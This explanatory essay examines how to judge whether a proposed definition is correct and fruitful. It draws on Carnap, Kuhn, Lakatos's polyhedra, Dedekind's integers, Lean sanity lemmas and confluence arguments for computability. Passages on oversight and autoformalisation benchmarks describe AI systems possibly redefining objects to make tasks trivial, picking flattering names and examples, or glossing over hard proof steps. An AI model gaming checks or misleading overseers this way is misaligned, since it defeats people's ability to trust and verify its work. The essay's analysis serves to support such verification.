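# How to judge whether a proposed concept is correct and fruitful

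## Why a proof checker cannot tell whether a definition is the right one

A definition fixes the meaning of a term using other terms that the reader already understands. Most new definitions serve a single article, but a few, such as that of a vector space, become the foundation of a whole theory. A proposed concept is a new notion that a person or a machine puts forward together with a definition. Computer programs can check the proof of a theorem line by line, but no comparable check exists for whether a definition is the right one. People instead judge a new concept by whether it fits familiar examples, agrees with rival definitions, stays simple, connects separate facts, leads to new theorems and finds users.

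These tests developed among people with roughly equal knowledge. AI systems now prove research-level statements, and they may also come to propose the concepts they use to state their results. Someone will then have to decide whether to rely on those concepts.

### What the checker certifies

Logicians treat a definition as an abbreviation. *Definitions in practice* (Coumans and Consoli, 2023) summarises the standard account, on which a definition is conservative (it adds no inferential power) and eliminable (any sentence containing the new term can be rewritten in the old vocabulary). In a proof, a definition therefore only lets us replace a term with its defining condition, or the reverse. For example, a whole number is even if it equals 2k for some whole number k. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we use the definition to write the numbers as 2j and 2k, reason without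 the word "even" to show that their sum is 2(j + k), and then use the definition again to call that sum even.

Mathematicians use the language Lean to write definitions and proofs that a computer can check. A small core program called the kernel does the checking. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as containing the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of the Lean Language Reference, a theorem the kernel accepts has a proof that "follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms declared" in the file and its imports. The same manual treats the meaning of the theorem's statement as a separate question.

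A small invented case shows the gap. An engineer wants assurance that a program S is safe, and writes down this definition:

Safe(S): at every step t, S sends no message to an address outside the company's network.

The program S deletes one customer record at each step and does nothing else. Deleting a record sends no message, so S sends nothing outside at any step and is therefore safe under the definition. The kernel would accept this proof, and correctly, even though S empties the database. The definition doesn't count destroying data as harm, and nothing in the proof reveals the omission. Because "Safe" can always be replaced by its definition, the theorem amounts to the claim that S sends nothing outside. The engineer could write "Purple" for "Safe" throughout and every step would still be valid, because the name affects only the people who read it.

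Stricter proof checking cannot establish that a formal statement means what the user intended. The Lean Language Reference describes a series of increasingly strict checks. Check marks in the editor show that the kernel has accepted a proof. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem exposes unfinished arguments. A tool called lean4checker replays stored proofs through the kernel. Another tool, comparator, builds the proof in a sandbox, can run a second, independently written checker, and confirms that the proved statement matches one that the user wrote beforehand in a trusted file. The manual reserves comparator for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI", and classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead. All these checks depend on the formal statement being the one the user meant. In case of doubt, the manual advises a careful investigation of the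 statement and every definition it refers to. Comparator also assumes that the user can write the statement unaided. If a machine invented the concept, the user would have to copy the definition from the machine's own file.

A partial solution is to state in advance what a definition must achieve and let the checker verify that it does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* recounts how the philosopher W. V. Quine treated the ordered pair this way. All that anyone needs from ordered pairs is that (x, y) = (z, w) only when x = z and y = w. Kuratowski's definition of (x, y) as the set {{x}, {x, y}} meets that condition, and a checker can confirm it. But a person had to see that this one condition was enough, and for a word like "safe", people disagree about which conditions a definition must meet.

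Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, quote Jeremy Avigad, a prominent advocate of the view that a correct informal proof is one that mathematicians could, with enough work, turn into a formal one. On his account, a formal derivation justifies the informal claim, provided mathematicians already agree that the formal statement expresses that claim. Weatherall and Wolfson go further, holding that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to serve its purpose in mathematics, and that generating correct proofs is not in itself a contribution. One can reject these stronger claims and still accept, with Avigad, that the agreement about what a formal statement means comes from people.

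### Correct definitions and fruitful concepts

"The right definition" can mean a correct one or a fruitful one. A correct definition captures the notion it was meant to capture, in old cases and new ones. Coumans and Consoli, drawing on Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, describe this as a match between an intended concept, which exists before the definition, and the concept that the definition induces. In the example above, the engineer intended "does no harm", but the definition induced "sends nothing outside". A fruitful definition introduces a concept that leads to significant results or explanations that were hard to reach without it.

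A concept can pass either test and fail the other. "Whole number whose digits add up to 17" is perfectly well defined but has little use. When biologists stopped counting whales as fish, they departed from the everyday meaning of "fish", but the change improved their research.

Fruitfulness also can't be measured by counting consequences, because any theorem has infinitely many. As Tappenden points out in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, from A one can always infer "A and A". He asks for significant consequences, and one mark of significance he proposes is that a result helps answer a "why?" question mathematicians already have. That standard matters for devices such as the Legendre symbol in number theory, which at first seems only to shorten the statement of a theorem. Tappenden also cites Michael Spivak's textbook remark about Stokes' theorem, which relates an integral over a region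 to an integral over its boundary. Spivak says the theorem is trivial because its terms have been properly defined, and that it has significant consequences. The difficulty lay in finding the definitions, but a proof checker's kernel accepts the proof just as it accepts any other short, valid one.

It also matters whether a definition sharpens an existing notion or introduces a new one. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass to be nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Of the nine familiar planets, only Pluto lost its status, and anyone could compare this result with earlier usage. *Definitions and Mathematical Knowledge* (Sereni, 2024) describes the usual procedure for such cases, which is to check whether the definition leaves out things it should cover or lets in things it should not, then adjust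 it and check again.

The definition of a wholly new term cannot be checked against earlier usage. On one traditional view, such a definition cannot be wrong, because it merely announces how someone will use a word. Carlo Cellucci, whose work Coumans and Consoli discuss, treats definitions as hypotheses proposed to solve problems, and a hypothesis can fail. For a new notion, "correct" can only mean that the definition agrees with the purpose and examples its proposer gave, so the judgement has to depend more on whether the notion is fruitful. The difficult proposals are those that seem to make an existing concept more precise but actually introduce a new one under the old name, as the definition of "safe" did in the example.

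### Carnap's criteria and Kuhn's

The best-known list of criteria for definitions comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Carnap called the replacement of an inexact concept by an exact one "explication", and gave four criteria for the new concept: similarity to the old one, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. He allowed the new concept to differ considerably from the old where this served the purpose, as when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish. He considered a concept fruitful if it appears in many universal statements, meaning laws in an empirical science or theorems in logic. He did not explain how to count these statements, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any of them can be given endless trivial variations. He used simplicity only to choose among candidates that already did well on the other three criteria.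 According to *Methodology*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on Carnap, all four criteria are matters of degree, and he did not offer the list as complete.

Carnap's work on "confirmation" showed that the word stood for two concepts. "Evidence E confirms hypothesis H" can mean that H is likely given E, so that P(H | E) exceeds some threshold such as 0.9, or that E makes H more likely than before, so that P(H | E) > P(H). Evidence that raises the probability of H from 0.01 to 0.2 confirms H only in the second sense, and evidence that lowers it from 0.99 to 0.95 confirms H only in the first. Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. The paradox arose because some of those assumptions fit the first sense and others fit the second. A proof checker would have found no error in Hempel's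 derivation, because the problem was the use of one word for both concepts. Carnap did not always keep them apart in the first edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability*.

Carnap denied that an explication could be exactly correct, since the concept it replaces is inexact. Peter Strawson objected that to replace a concept is "to change the subject" and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap answered that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once someone states them precisely. That may be true of some philosophical puzzles, but for somebody who has to rely on the word "safe", a change of subject is the danger. A notion that is vague at the edges can also still have clear central cases. Wiping a customer database, for example, is harm on any reading. So correctness remains a usable standard wherever there are cases that nobody disputes.

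In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, a chapter of his 1977 book *The Essential Tension*, Thomas Kuhn names accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as standards for judging scientific theories. People often apply them to concepts too. Kuhn thought that scientists share these standards but that the standards don't settle which theory to choose, because each is imprecise and they conflict with one another. Copernicus's astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. It was also less consistent with the accepted physics, which explained how stones fall and how water pumps work. Which system was simpler depended on what one counted. Computing a planet's position took about as much work in either, but to explain the broad pattern of the motions Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy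 needed two. Chemists who compared the oxygen and phlogiston theories of combustion could likewise disagree about which successes mattered more without violating any of the standards.

*Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses an argument by Okasha, who applied Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to the choice between rival theories. If all we have is a ranking of the theories on each virtue, no rule that meets certain reasonable conditions can combine those rankings into one overall ranking. Someone judging proposed concepts against a checklist therefore needs more than a ranking of the candidates on each criterion. They also need something like a measure of how much better one candidate does than another.

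### What mathematicians report

Most writing about definitions in mathematical research rests on case studies and philosophers' intuitions. Coumans and Consoli instead interviewed thirteen research mathematicians, recruited through Dutch universities, for about an hour or more each. They asked the mathematicians to give examples of good and bad definitions and to describe the last definition they had made.

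The mathematicians wanted definitions to be short, minimal, simple and powerful, but their reasons for preferring one to another depended heavily on the task. One explained that abstract definitions tend to give short, elegant proofs but are poor at building intuition, while concrete ones do the opposite. Others had preferences about foundations. One liked to define a prime as a number with exactly two divisors, because anyone can check this by listing the number's divisors. The equivalent definition, that a prime which divides a product must divide one of its factors, involves infinitely many products. A proof that two definitions are equivalent does not remove this kind of preference. Kuhn's point about weights seems to hold even within a single discipline and for a single concept.

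One interviewee said that rigour matters more in definitions than in proofs, and that explaining a definition to a proof checker is the ultimate test of its precision. But this tests only precision, so a definition such as "sends no message outside the network" passes easily, whether or not it is the right one.

Some interviewees also described influences from outside mathematics. One researcher spent an afternoon in a library looking through dictionaries for a name, and credits part of her concept's success to the word she found. If she is right, a well-chosen name could presumably help a bad concept spread too. Another introduced a definition after a referee's comments, to make the article's story clearer. These are recollections from a small sample, and Coumans and Consoli warn that they show how mathematicians experience defining, which may differ from how they do it. An interviewer also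 has little chance to challenge the mathematics.

### The overseer's problem

In these accounts, colleagues judge each other's definitions. One interviewee said she writes for mathematicians who already have a good grasp of what she is working on. Such readers can notice an omitted case and tell a deep theorem from a restatement.

An overseer, the person who must decide whether to accept and rely on a proposed concept, may have none of that knowledge. The proposer may be a system more capable than any human, and it can choose the name, examples and theorems that show the concept at its best. Carnap's similarity test requires the overseer to think of cases the proposer did not mention, and the test of fruitfulness requires a sense of which results matter. Weatherall and Wolfson describe a debate among mathematicians about AI systems that might one day prove theorems beyond human understanding.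 A kernel could still check those proofs, but the overseer would have only the manual's advice to investigate all the definitions in them carefully.

Researchers have so far tested AI on mathematics only through proofs. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten unpublished research problems and recruited thirty expert referees to grade the answers. For seven of the problems, at least one system's solution passed. The referees repeatedly found that the solutions covered routine steps in detail but glossed over the hardest ones, a fault that a reader without their training could easily miss. And the organisers already had a human proof for each of these problems. In the same document, dated 10 June 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues rate finding the right definitions as at least as important as proving theorems, but write that they "do not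 have concrete proposals" for experiments to measure whether AI systems produce useful definitions.

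## Testing the concept on known cases

The most direct way to test a definition is to apply it to known cases, which are objects whose status people already agree on. For example, "polyhedron" usually means a solid with flat faces. A cube is clearly a polyhedron and a ball clearly isn't, so a definition that excludes the cube or includes the ball has failed. People may disagree about a cube with a sealed hollow inside, so it isn't a known case.

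The tester should list clear members, clear non-members and disputed cases before reading the definition, because someone who has already read it will tend to think of examples that suit it. An overseer who doesn't know the subject will find these lists hard to write. The tester then withholds some of the clear cases and shows the proposer the rest. The withheld cases matter most, because a proposer can always fit a definition to examples they have seen.

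Next, the tester applies the definition exactly as written, without adjusting it to fit what its author must have meant. The disputed cases have no agreed answer, so they can't show that the definition is wrong, but they do show what else a person who accepts it would have to accept.

Every mismatch means deciding what to revise. The definition may be wrong. The accepted classification of the case may be wrong, as it was when biologists counted whales as fish. Or people may have expected a theorem to hold for the concept when it is false or true only in a narrower form.

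The definition and the lists have to stay fixed while the test is running. Schlimm (2011), in *Mathematical concepts and investigative practice*, contrasts two views of concepts. In the first, which he associates with the logician Gottlob Frege, a concept has sharp boundaries that never move. In the second, which he associates with Imre Lakatos, mathematicians stretch and narrow concepts as they learn more. Logic requires fixed concepts, which Schlimm illustrates with an example from Henri Poincaré. Two soldiers in the same regiment are in the same brigade, but that conclusion can be false if one of them transfers during the reasoning. Schlimm argues that an account of mathematics needs both views. A tester needs both too, keeping the concept fixed during the test and revising it only after all the results are in.

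### Lakatos's polyhedra

Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, studied how mathematicians make these decisions. He wrote it as a conversation between a teacher and pupils, with the real history in the footnotes. The class discusses a formula that Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750. If V is the number of corners (vertices) of a polyhedron, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

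The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy. It treats the polyhedron as a hollow shell of thin rubber. Cutting out one face and stretching the rest flat leaves a network with one face fewer, so V − E + F should now be 1. Drawing diagonals until every region is a triangle doesn't change the total, because each diagonal adds one edge and one face. The triangles are then removed one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, which gives 1, as required. Many nineteenth-century mathematicians thought this proof was conclusive.

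The pupils then produce solids that break the formula:

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubic hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Two tetrahedra joined along one edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Square picture frame, with a seam at each corner | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Small cube sitting on the middle of a larger one | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |
| "Urchin" made of 12 five-pointed stars | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 |
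| Cylinder | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Some of these came from outside mathematics. The mathematician Lhuilier thought of the hollow cube after seeing crystals enclosed in other crystals in a friend's mineral collection.

The result of testing a known case can depend on other definitions. Whether the picture frame breaks the formula, for example, depends on what counts as a face. The total is 0 only if the front and back each have a seam at every corner, which divides each of them into four faces. Without the seams, the front and back are each a single ring-shaped face, and the total is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2.

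One of the pupils, Delta, protects the theorem by changing the definition, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. When another pupil brings up the hollow cube, Delta says that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra. When the joined tetrahedra appear, he adds that exactly two faces must meet at every edge. To exclude the picture frame, he requires every point in space to lie on at least one plane that cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon. The frame fails because no plane through a point in its hole cuts it in a single polygon. The French mathematician de Jonquières proposed this last condition in 1890. Lakatos notes that it also excludes some solids that have dents but no holes.

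Monster-barring can also make a theorem true by definition. A pupil suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would end the argument but leave nothing to investigate. Richard Baltzer made much the same suggestion in 1860. The teacher calls monster-barring "sometimes deft but always ad hoc". Even so, some of Delta's changes lasted. In 1865 August Möbius introduced the rule that two faces meet at every edge to exclude the joined tetrahedra, and later textbooks repeated it. A new clause deserves more trust if it proves useful for something other than excluding the case that prompted it.

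One can also redescribe the case, which Lakatos calls monster-adjustment. If one sees the urchin's 12 stars as 60 small triangles, it has 90 edges and 32 corners, and V − E + F = 2. Louis Poinsot treated such star-shaped solids as counterexamples in 1809, but in 1858 he wrote that the formula held for them. Matthiessen found "hidden" edges and faces in every apparent exception. If one can redescribe cases this freely, no case can ever count against a definition.

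Exception-barring leaves the definition alone and restricts the theorem. The simplest way is to list the exceptions, for instance by stating the formula for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels, but nobody knows when the list is complete. Lhuilier and his editor thought his list was complete, but it lacked the joined tetrahedra, which Hessel noticed twenty years later. It is safer to claim the formula only for convex polyhedra, which have no dents, but this restriction excludes too many solids that satisfy the formula. For example, pushing a dent into a cube's surface need not change the number of corners, edges or faces. Convexity also doesn't explain why the convex polyhedra satisfy the formula.

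The teacher prefers lemma-incorporation, which takes the step of the proof that fails for the counterexample and makes it a condition of the theorem. The picture frame will not stretch flat after a face is removed, so the teacher restricts the theorem to "simple" polyhedra, meaning those that will. The small cube on top of the larger one passes this test but gives 3. Here the proof fails at the diagonals, because the small cube leaves a ring-shaped face around its base, and a single cut from the inner edge of a ring to the outer edge doesn't divide it in two. The teacher therefore also requires every face to be "simply connected", meaning that it falls into two pieces when cut along a diagonal.

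Lemma-incorporation requires careful study of the proof, and each new condition reduces the number of polyhedra that the theorem covers. The conditions can also exclude solids that satisfy the formula. The great stellated dodecahedron, a relative of the urchin, has 20 corners, 30 edges and 12 star-shaped faces, so its total is 2, but Cauchy's proof does not apply to it. However, the method gives a reason for each condition. For example, following the proof shows which step fails for a polyhedron with a tunnel, which a list of exceptions alone would not show.

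The class set out to prove something about a familiar word and ended up with new concepts. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), a reply to Lakatos, points out that the solids with V − E + F = 2 were worth marking off because they are the ones that can be deformed into a sphere. This holds only if every face is simply connected. The small cube on the larger one deforms into a sphere but gives 3, and the picture frame without seams gives 2 but is a ring. Lakatos notes that the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus forgot this condition when he divided the globe into countries and wrote that the formula holds whatever the political situation. San Marino lies entirely inside Italy, which makes Italy a ring-shaped face.

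This history gives anyone judging a proposed concept a reason to find out why a mismatch occurs before choosing what to give up, and to recheck the whole list after every change. A clause that removes one bad case may also remove good ones, as de Jonquières's did.

### What a pass proves

Suppose that a definition gives the wrong answer in 5% of cases. It has a 0.95 chance of being right about one case drawn at random, and its chance of being right about 60 such cases is

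0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046.

A definition this bad would therefore pass a test of 60 held-out cases with probability below 0.05. The test is much weaker against rarer errors. A definition that errs in 1% of cases passes with probability 0.55, and it takes about 300 cases to bring that below 0.05. As a rule of thumb, the number of cases needed is 3 divided by the error rate.

The calculation holds for one definition and one fresh set of cases. If the proposer repairs the definition after learning which cases it failed, those cases are no longer held out, and the next test needs new ones. A proposer can also try many definitions and submit whichever passes. If twenty definitions each err in 5% of cases, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes all 60 cases is about 0.61. The tester should therefore find out how many definitions the proposer tried, or keep the results secret until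 the proposer has settled on one.

The held-out cases must also resemble the cases that will matter later, which is a harder condition to meet. Euler checked his formula on prisms, pyramids and similar solids. One of the pupils in Lakatos's dialogue explains that exceptions took so long to appear because people had been dealing mostly with convex polyhedra. Any random sample of convex polyhedra would have satisfied the formula, whether it contained sixty or sixty thousand. The figure of 0.046 therefore doesn't apply to solids with tunnels if the tester never draws one.

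One definition of "integer" worked until mathematicians reached a new kind of case. Ordinary integers lie inside the rational numbers, Q. Number theorists often enlarge Q by adding a new number α and everything they can make from it and the rationals by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. They write the result as Q(α) and must decide which of its members to call integers. As Tappenden explains, the obvious answer is Z[α], the numbers made from α and the ordinary integers by adding, subtracting and multiplying, but not dividing. Carl Friedrich Gauss and Ernst Kummer used this definition, and it was right for the cases they worked on. When α is i, the square root of −1, it gives the numbers a + bi, where a and b are ordinary integers.

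Kummer worked with roots of unity, numbers with some power equal to 1. If α is a root of unity, Z[α] is always the right choice, so someone who took held-out cases only from Kummer's number systems would never have found a mistake.

The choice fails for Q(√5). Every member of this system has the form a + b√5 with a and b rational, and Z[√5] contains those in which a and b are ordinary integers. Now consider the number φ = (1 + √5)/2. Its square is (3 + √5)/2, which equals φ + 1, so φ solves the equation

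x² − x − 1 = 0.

In 1871 Richard Dedekind gave the definition that mathematicians still use. A number is an integer if it solves a polynomial equation with ordinary integer coefficients and a leading coefficient of 1. By this definition φ is an integer, but it is not in Z[√5], because writing it as a + b√5 requires a and b to both be 1/2.

Dedekind's definition excludes ordinary fractions, even though it admits φ, which a monster-barrer might refuse to call an integer because it looks like a fraction. The number 1/2 solves 2x − 1 = 0, but the leading coefficient there is 2, and 1/2 solves no equation of the required kind. The rational numbers that satisfy the definition are exactly the ordinary integers.

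The older choice is also inconsistent. Since √20 = 2√5, the systems Q(√5) and Q(√20) contain the same numbers. But √5 belongs to Z[√5] and not to Z[√20], so whether √5 is an integer depends on which number someone used to build the system. A tester could have discovered this without knowing the right definition.

Leaving out φ also spoils factorisation. In Z[√5] the number 4 has two factorisations, 2 × 2 and (√5 + 1)(√5 − 1), and none of these factors breaks down further. Once φ counts as an integer, so does 1/φ, which equals φ − 1. The second pair of factors is then 2φ and 2/φ, so the two factorisations differ only trivially, as 2 × 3 and (−2) × (−3) do for 6. Dedekind's definition doesn't make numbers factor uniquely in every system. For that he had to factor certain collections of numbers, called ideals, instead. But in Q(√5) everything favours keeping φ and changing the definition that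 excludes it.

### Sanity lemmas

People who write definitions for a formal library, a collection of definitions and machine-checked proofs, can turn known cases into small theorems called sanity lemmas, similar to programmers' sanity checks. One states that something satisfies the definition, another that something else doesn't, and a third that the definition agrees with the old notion where the old notion applies. For Dedekind's integers, the lemmas could state that φ is an integer, that 1/2 is not, and that the integers of Q are the ordinary ones. Mathlib, the main library for Lean, includes a proof of the last of these.

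A lemma showing that at least one thing satisfies the definition guards against empty concepts. For example, if a "special" number is defined as a prime divisible by 4, no special numbers exist, so any statement about all of them is true because there can be no exceptions. Lean's kernel will accept proofs both that every special number is odd and that every special number is even.

The cylinder caused Lakatos's pupils a problem of this sort. They had required that any diagonal of a face, meaning a line between two corners that are not neighbours, must cut the face in two. The cylinder has no corners and therefore no diagonals, so its faces meet the requirement automatically. A pupil repaired the definition by adding that a face must have at least one diagonal. But triangles have no diagonals either, because each corner is next to the other two, so the repaired definition rejects every triangular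 face and with them the tetrahedron, the simplest polyhedron. Trying to prove a one-line lemma that a triangle satisfies the definition would have revealed the mistake.

Once somebody has proved such lemmas, the computer can recheck them with almost no effort whenever the definition changes. For a notion with several independent definitions, such as computability, a proof that they agree is a further check. But sanity lemmas cover only the cases that someone thought to include. The engineer in the earlier example defined a safe program as one that sends no message outside the company's network. A program that does nothing satisfies this definition, and a program that emails customer records to a stranger does not. For programs whose only possible harm is leaking data, the definition agrees with the ordinary meaning of "safe". All three lemmas hold, but the program that deletes the database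 still counts as safe. The lemmas missed this problem because nobody had listed a program that does harm without sending anything.

### How often models formalise definitions wrongly

Researchers have begun to measure how well language models translate ordinary mathematical text into formal language, a task they call autoformalisation. *Formalizing Complex Mathematical Statements with LLMs* (Zhang, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) tested this on definitions. The researchers asked three models to write definitions of machine-learning concepts, taken from Wikipedia and research papers, in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. With no examples to follow, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote code that Isabelle accepted for 5 of 46 Wikipedia definitions and 4 of 30 from papers. On a standard set of simpler competition problems, Isabelle accepted about a quarter of its attempts. The most common fault in the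 definitions was a reference to something the model had not defined. When the researchers returned each attempt and told the model whether it had passed, the totals rose only to 6 and 5.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones write formal mathematics far better. The scores also measure only whether Isabelle accepted the code, so the share of definitions with the right meaning may have been even lower.

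Human judgement can change such figures a great deal. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) discusses a leading autoformalisation model with a reported accuracy of 97%. When a Lean expert judged its output, the accuracy was 67%. If both figures describe the same set of outputs, at least 30% of them passed the original evaluation but were wrong. The figures are for formalisation in general, so the rate for definitions alone could be higher or lower.

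The most recent benchmark, *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem by having people write every definition needed to state its theorems. Experts with at least a PhD formalised 341 theorems from 24 advanced mathematical sources, along with these definitions. Another expert then reviewed each formalisation. The models had to prove the theorems and could add their own definitions. The best of the nine models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 281 of the 341 tasks, and 73% of its solutions introduced new definitions.

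That result is weak evidence that the new definitions were right. The final theorem uses only the experts' definitions, so a model could give a helper concept a misleading name, or define it oddly, and still produce a valid proof. To protect the experts' definitions, Arnal and colleagues ran every solution through Lean's comparator tool. They explain that without strict checks, a model could cheat by redefining key mathematical objects to make the task trivial.

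None of these figures measures how often current models write definitions that a proof checker accepts but that mean something other than what was intended. Proof scores are a poor substitute for that rate, because the checker helps models a great deal with proofs but not with what a definition means. On a sample of 72 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 when it could run its attempts through Lean, but only 4 when Arnal and colleagues removed both tools for doing so.

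## Checking whether independent definitions agree

Another way to test a definition is to have several people define the same notion separately and see whether their definitions are equivalent, meaning that they pick out exactly the same things. If people who started from different ideas reach equivalent definitions, a likely explanation is that there was a definite notion to find and they found it. The logician Robin Gandy called this inference the "argument by confluence".

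A proof that two definitions are equivalent covers every case, including those nobody has thought of, while known cases test a definition at only a limited number of points. The proof must show that each definition covers everything the other does. A proof checker can verify both directions, but it can't verify that the definitions came from separate attempts, which the argument from agreement also requires.

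### Three definitions of computability

The best-known example comes from the theory of computation. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called for a mechanical method of deciding whether any given formula of first-order logic, the basic logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", is provable. People could recognise such a method without defining "mechanical method", but proving that none exists requires a definition that covers every possible method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) informally defines a method as mechanical, or "effective", if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, and can be carried out by a person using only pencil and paper and no insight. "No insight" is too vague to use in a proof.

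Alonzo Church, at Princeton, made the first proposal. He had designed a formal system as a new foundation for mathematics. Zach recounts in *Kurt Gödel and Computability Theory* that Church's students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser showed that the system contradicted itself, but a consistent part of it survived as the λ-calculus. A function is λ-definable if repeated substitution in this notation produces its values. The number 3, for example, is an expression that applies a function three times. Adding to a number is easy because one can apply the function more times, but subtracting 1 is hard because nothing in the notation undoes an application. Church had almost convinced himself that it was impossible when Kleene worked out how to do it in 1932. After that, every computable function Kleene tried turned out to be λ-definable, and by early 1934 Church was suggesting that all computable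 functions were.

Kurt Gödel, who was visiting Princeton, called this proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church replied that if Gödel would offer any definition that seemed even partly satisfactory, Church would undertake to prove that λ-definability included it (Chen 2026, *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1*). This was a risky promise, because Church was predicting a result about a definition he hadn't seen.

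Gödel presented a definition in his lectures of 1934, building on a suggestion from Jacques Herbrand. A function is general recursive if a set of equations fixes each of its values and one can compute those values by substitution. Addition, for example, follows from two equations:

x + 0 = x

x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1.

Church and Kleene proved that the general recursive functions are exactly the λ-definable ones, and published the result in 1936. Church cited this equivalence between two "widely different" definitions as evidence that both were right.

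Gödel had reason to be cautious, because an earlier class of functions had seemed to include every function that can be computed mechanically, but did not. The primitive recursive functions, introduced in 1923, include all the usual operations of arithmetic. Multiplication is repeated addition, raising to a power is repeated multiplication, and every further operation built this way is also primitive recursive. Anyone with enough time could also mechanically compute the function that takes a number n and applies the nth operation in this series to n and n. But this function grows faster than every primitive recursive function, so it is outside the class. Ackermann described a function of this kind in 1928. Gödel later said that in 1934 he was "not at all convinced" that his own definition covered every possible kind of recursion. Proving it equivalent to Church's definition could not settle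 the question, because both might have left out the same functions.

Alan Turing, working in Cambridge, began with what a person does when computing. The person writes symbols in squares on paper and can tell apart only finitely many kinds of symbol. They see a limited number of squares at once and can shift their attention only a limited distance. Their next step depends on the symbols they see and their state of mind, and only finitely many states of mind matter. Each step changes at most one symbol. Turing showed that a simple machine that moves along a tape one square at a time and follows a finite table of instructions can compute anything that a person with these limits can.

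Turing learned of Church's proposal while preparing his paper for publication. He added an outline of a proof that the two definitions are equivalent, and published a fuller proof in 1937. Such proofs translate each definition into the other. One part constructs a machine that carries out the substitutions of the λ-calculus. The other part codes any given machine's tape and state as a number and shows that the step from each number to the next is λ-definable.

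According to Kleene, Gödel accepted Church's thesis only after he saw Turing's formulation, which he called "correct … beyond any doubt". The equivalence of Church's definition and Gödel's own hadn't persuaded him, but Turing argued from what computing involves that no computable function could be missing. The equivalence proofs then extended this argument to the older definitions. Critics could also dispute specific parts of Turing's argument. Gödel himself later questioned its assumption that a person's states of mind must be finite in number, since the mind keeps developing as it is used.

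### The squeezing argument

The logician Georg Kreisel thought that equivalence gave little support to Church's thesis. In 1965 he asked, "What excludes the case of a systematic error?" Two years later, he described a way to connect an informal notion directly to exact ones by trapping it between two exact notions and then proving that those two are the same. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) identifies his 1967 paper as the source of this method, known as the squeezing argument.

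Kreisel applied it to logical validity. An argument is valid, informally, if no way of interpreting its non-logical words makes the premises true and the conclusion false. For arguments in first-order logic, the reasoning has three steps:

1. If an argument has a proof in a standard system of rules, it is valid. Each rule leads only from truths to truths, so a chain of rules does too.
2. If an argument is valid, it holds in every set-theoretic model. A model consists of a set of objects, together with a choice of what each name refers to and which objects each predicate applies to. A model in which the premises are true and the conclusion false is one of the interpretations that validity forbids.
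3. If an argument holds in every set-theoretic model, it has a proof. This is the completeness theorem, which Gödel proved in 1929.

The steps form a loop:

provable → informally valid → holds in every model → provable.

Anything that meets one of the three conditions therefore meets the other two.

The argument "All F are G; a is G; therefore a is F" illustrates the second step. Let F mean "multiple of 4", G mean "even number", and a be 6. The premises are then true and the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid.

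The loop shows that an argument that meets the exact definition, by holding in every set-theoretic model, also holds when its words range over all sets. This needs showing because set theory has no set of all sets, so no model contains every set. The third step shows that any argument that holds in every model has a proof, and the first step shows that any argument with a proof is valid under every interpretation. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, points out that the second step needs only models made of natural numbers, so even people who have doubts about large sets can accept it.

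A squeezing argument needs an exact condition that is undoubtedly sufficient for the informal notion, another that is undoubtedly necessary, and a theorem that everything meeting the second condition also meets the first. The theorem is usually missing. In Smith's example, a man over seven feet is tall and a tall man is over five feet, but many men are between those heights. Similarly, a program that does nothing is safe, and a safe program neither leaks nor destroys data, but a huge number of programs meet the second condition without meeting the first. Even in logic the theorem isn't always available. For example, second-order logic, which also allows statements about "all properties", has no complete system of proof on its standard interpretation.

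The informal notion must also already be fairly precise. Smith gives the example "The cup contains water, so it contains H₂O." The conclusion can't be false if the premise is true, but that depends on what "water" means, not on the argument's form. Everyday ideas about validity don't settle whether such an argument is valid. Kreisel's argument works only for someone who has already decided to judge validity by form. Smith therefore concludes that it fixes the boundaries of a partly sharpened notion, not of validity as people understand it before studying logic.

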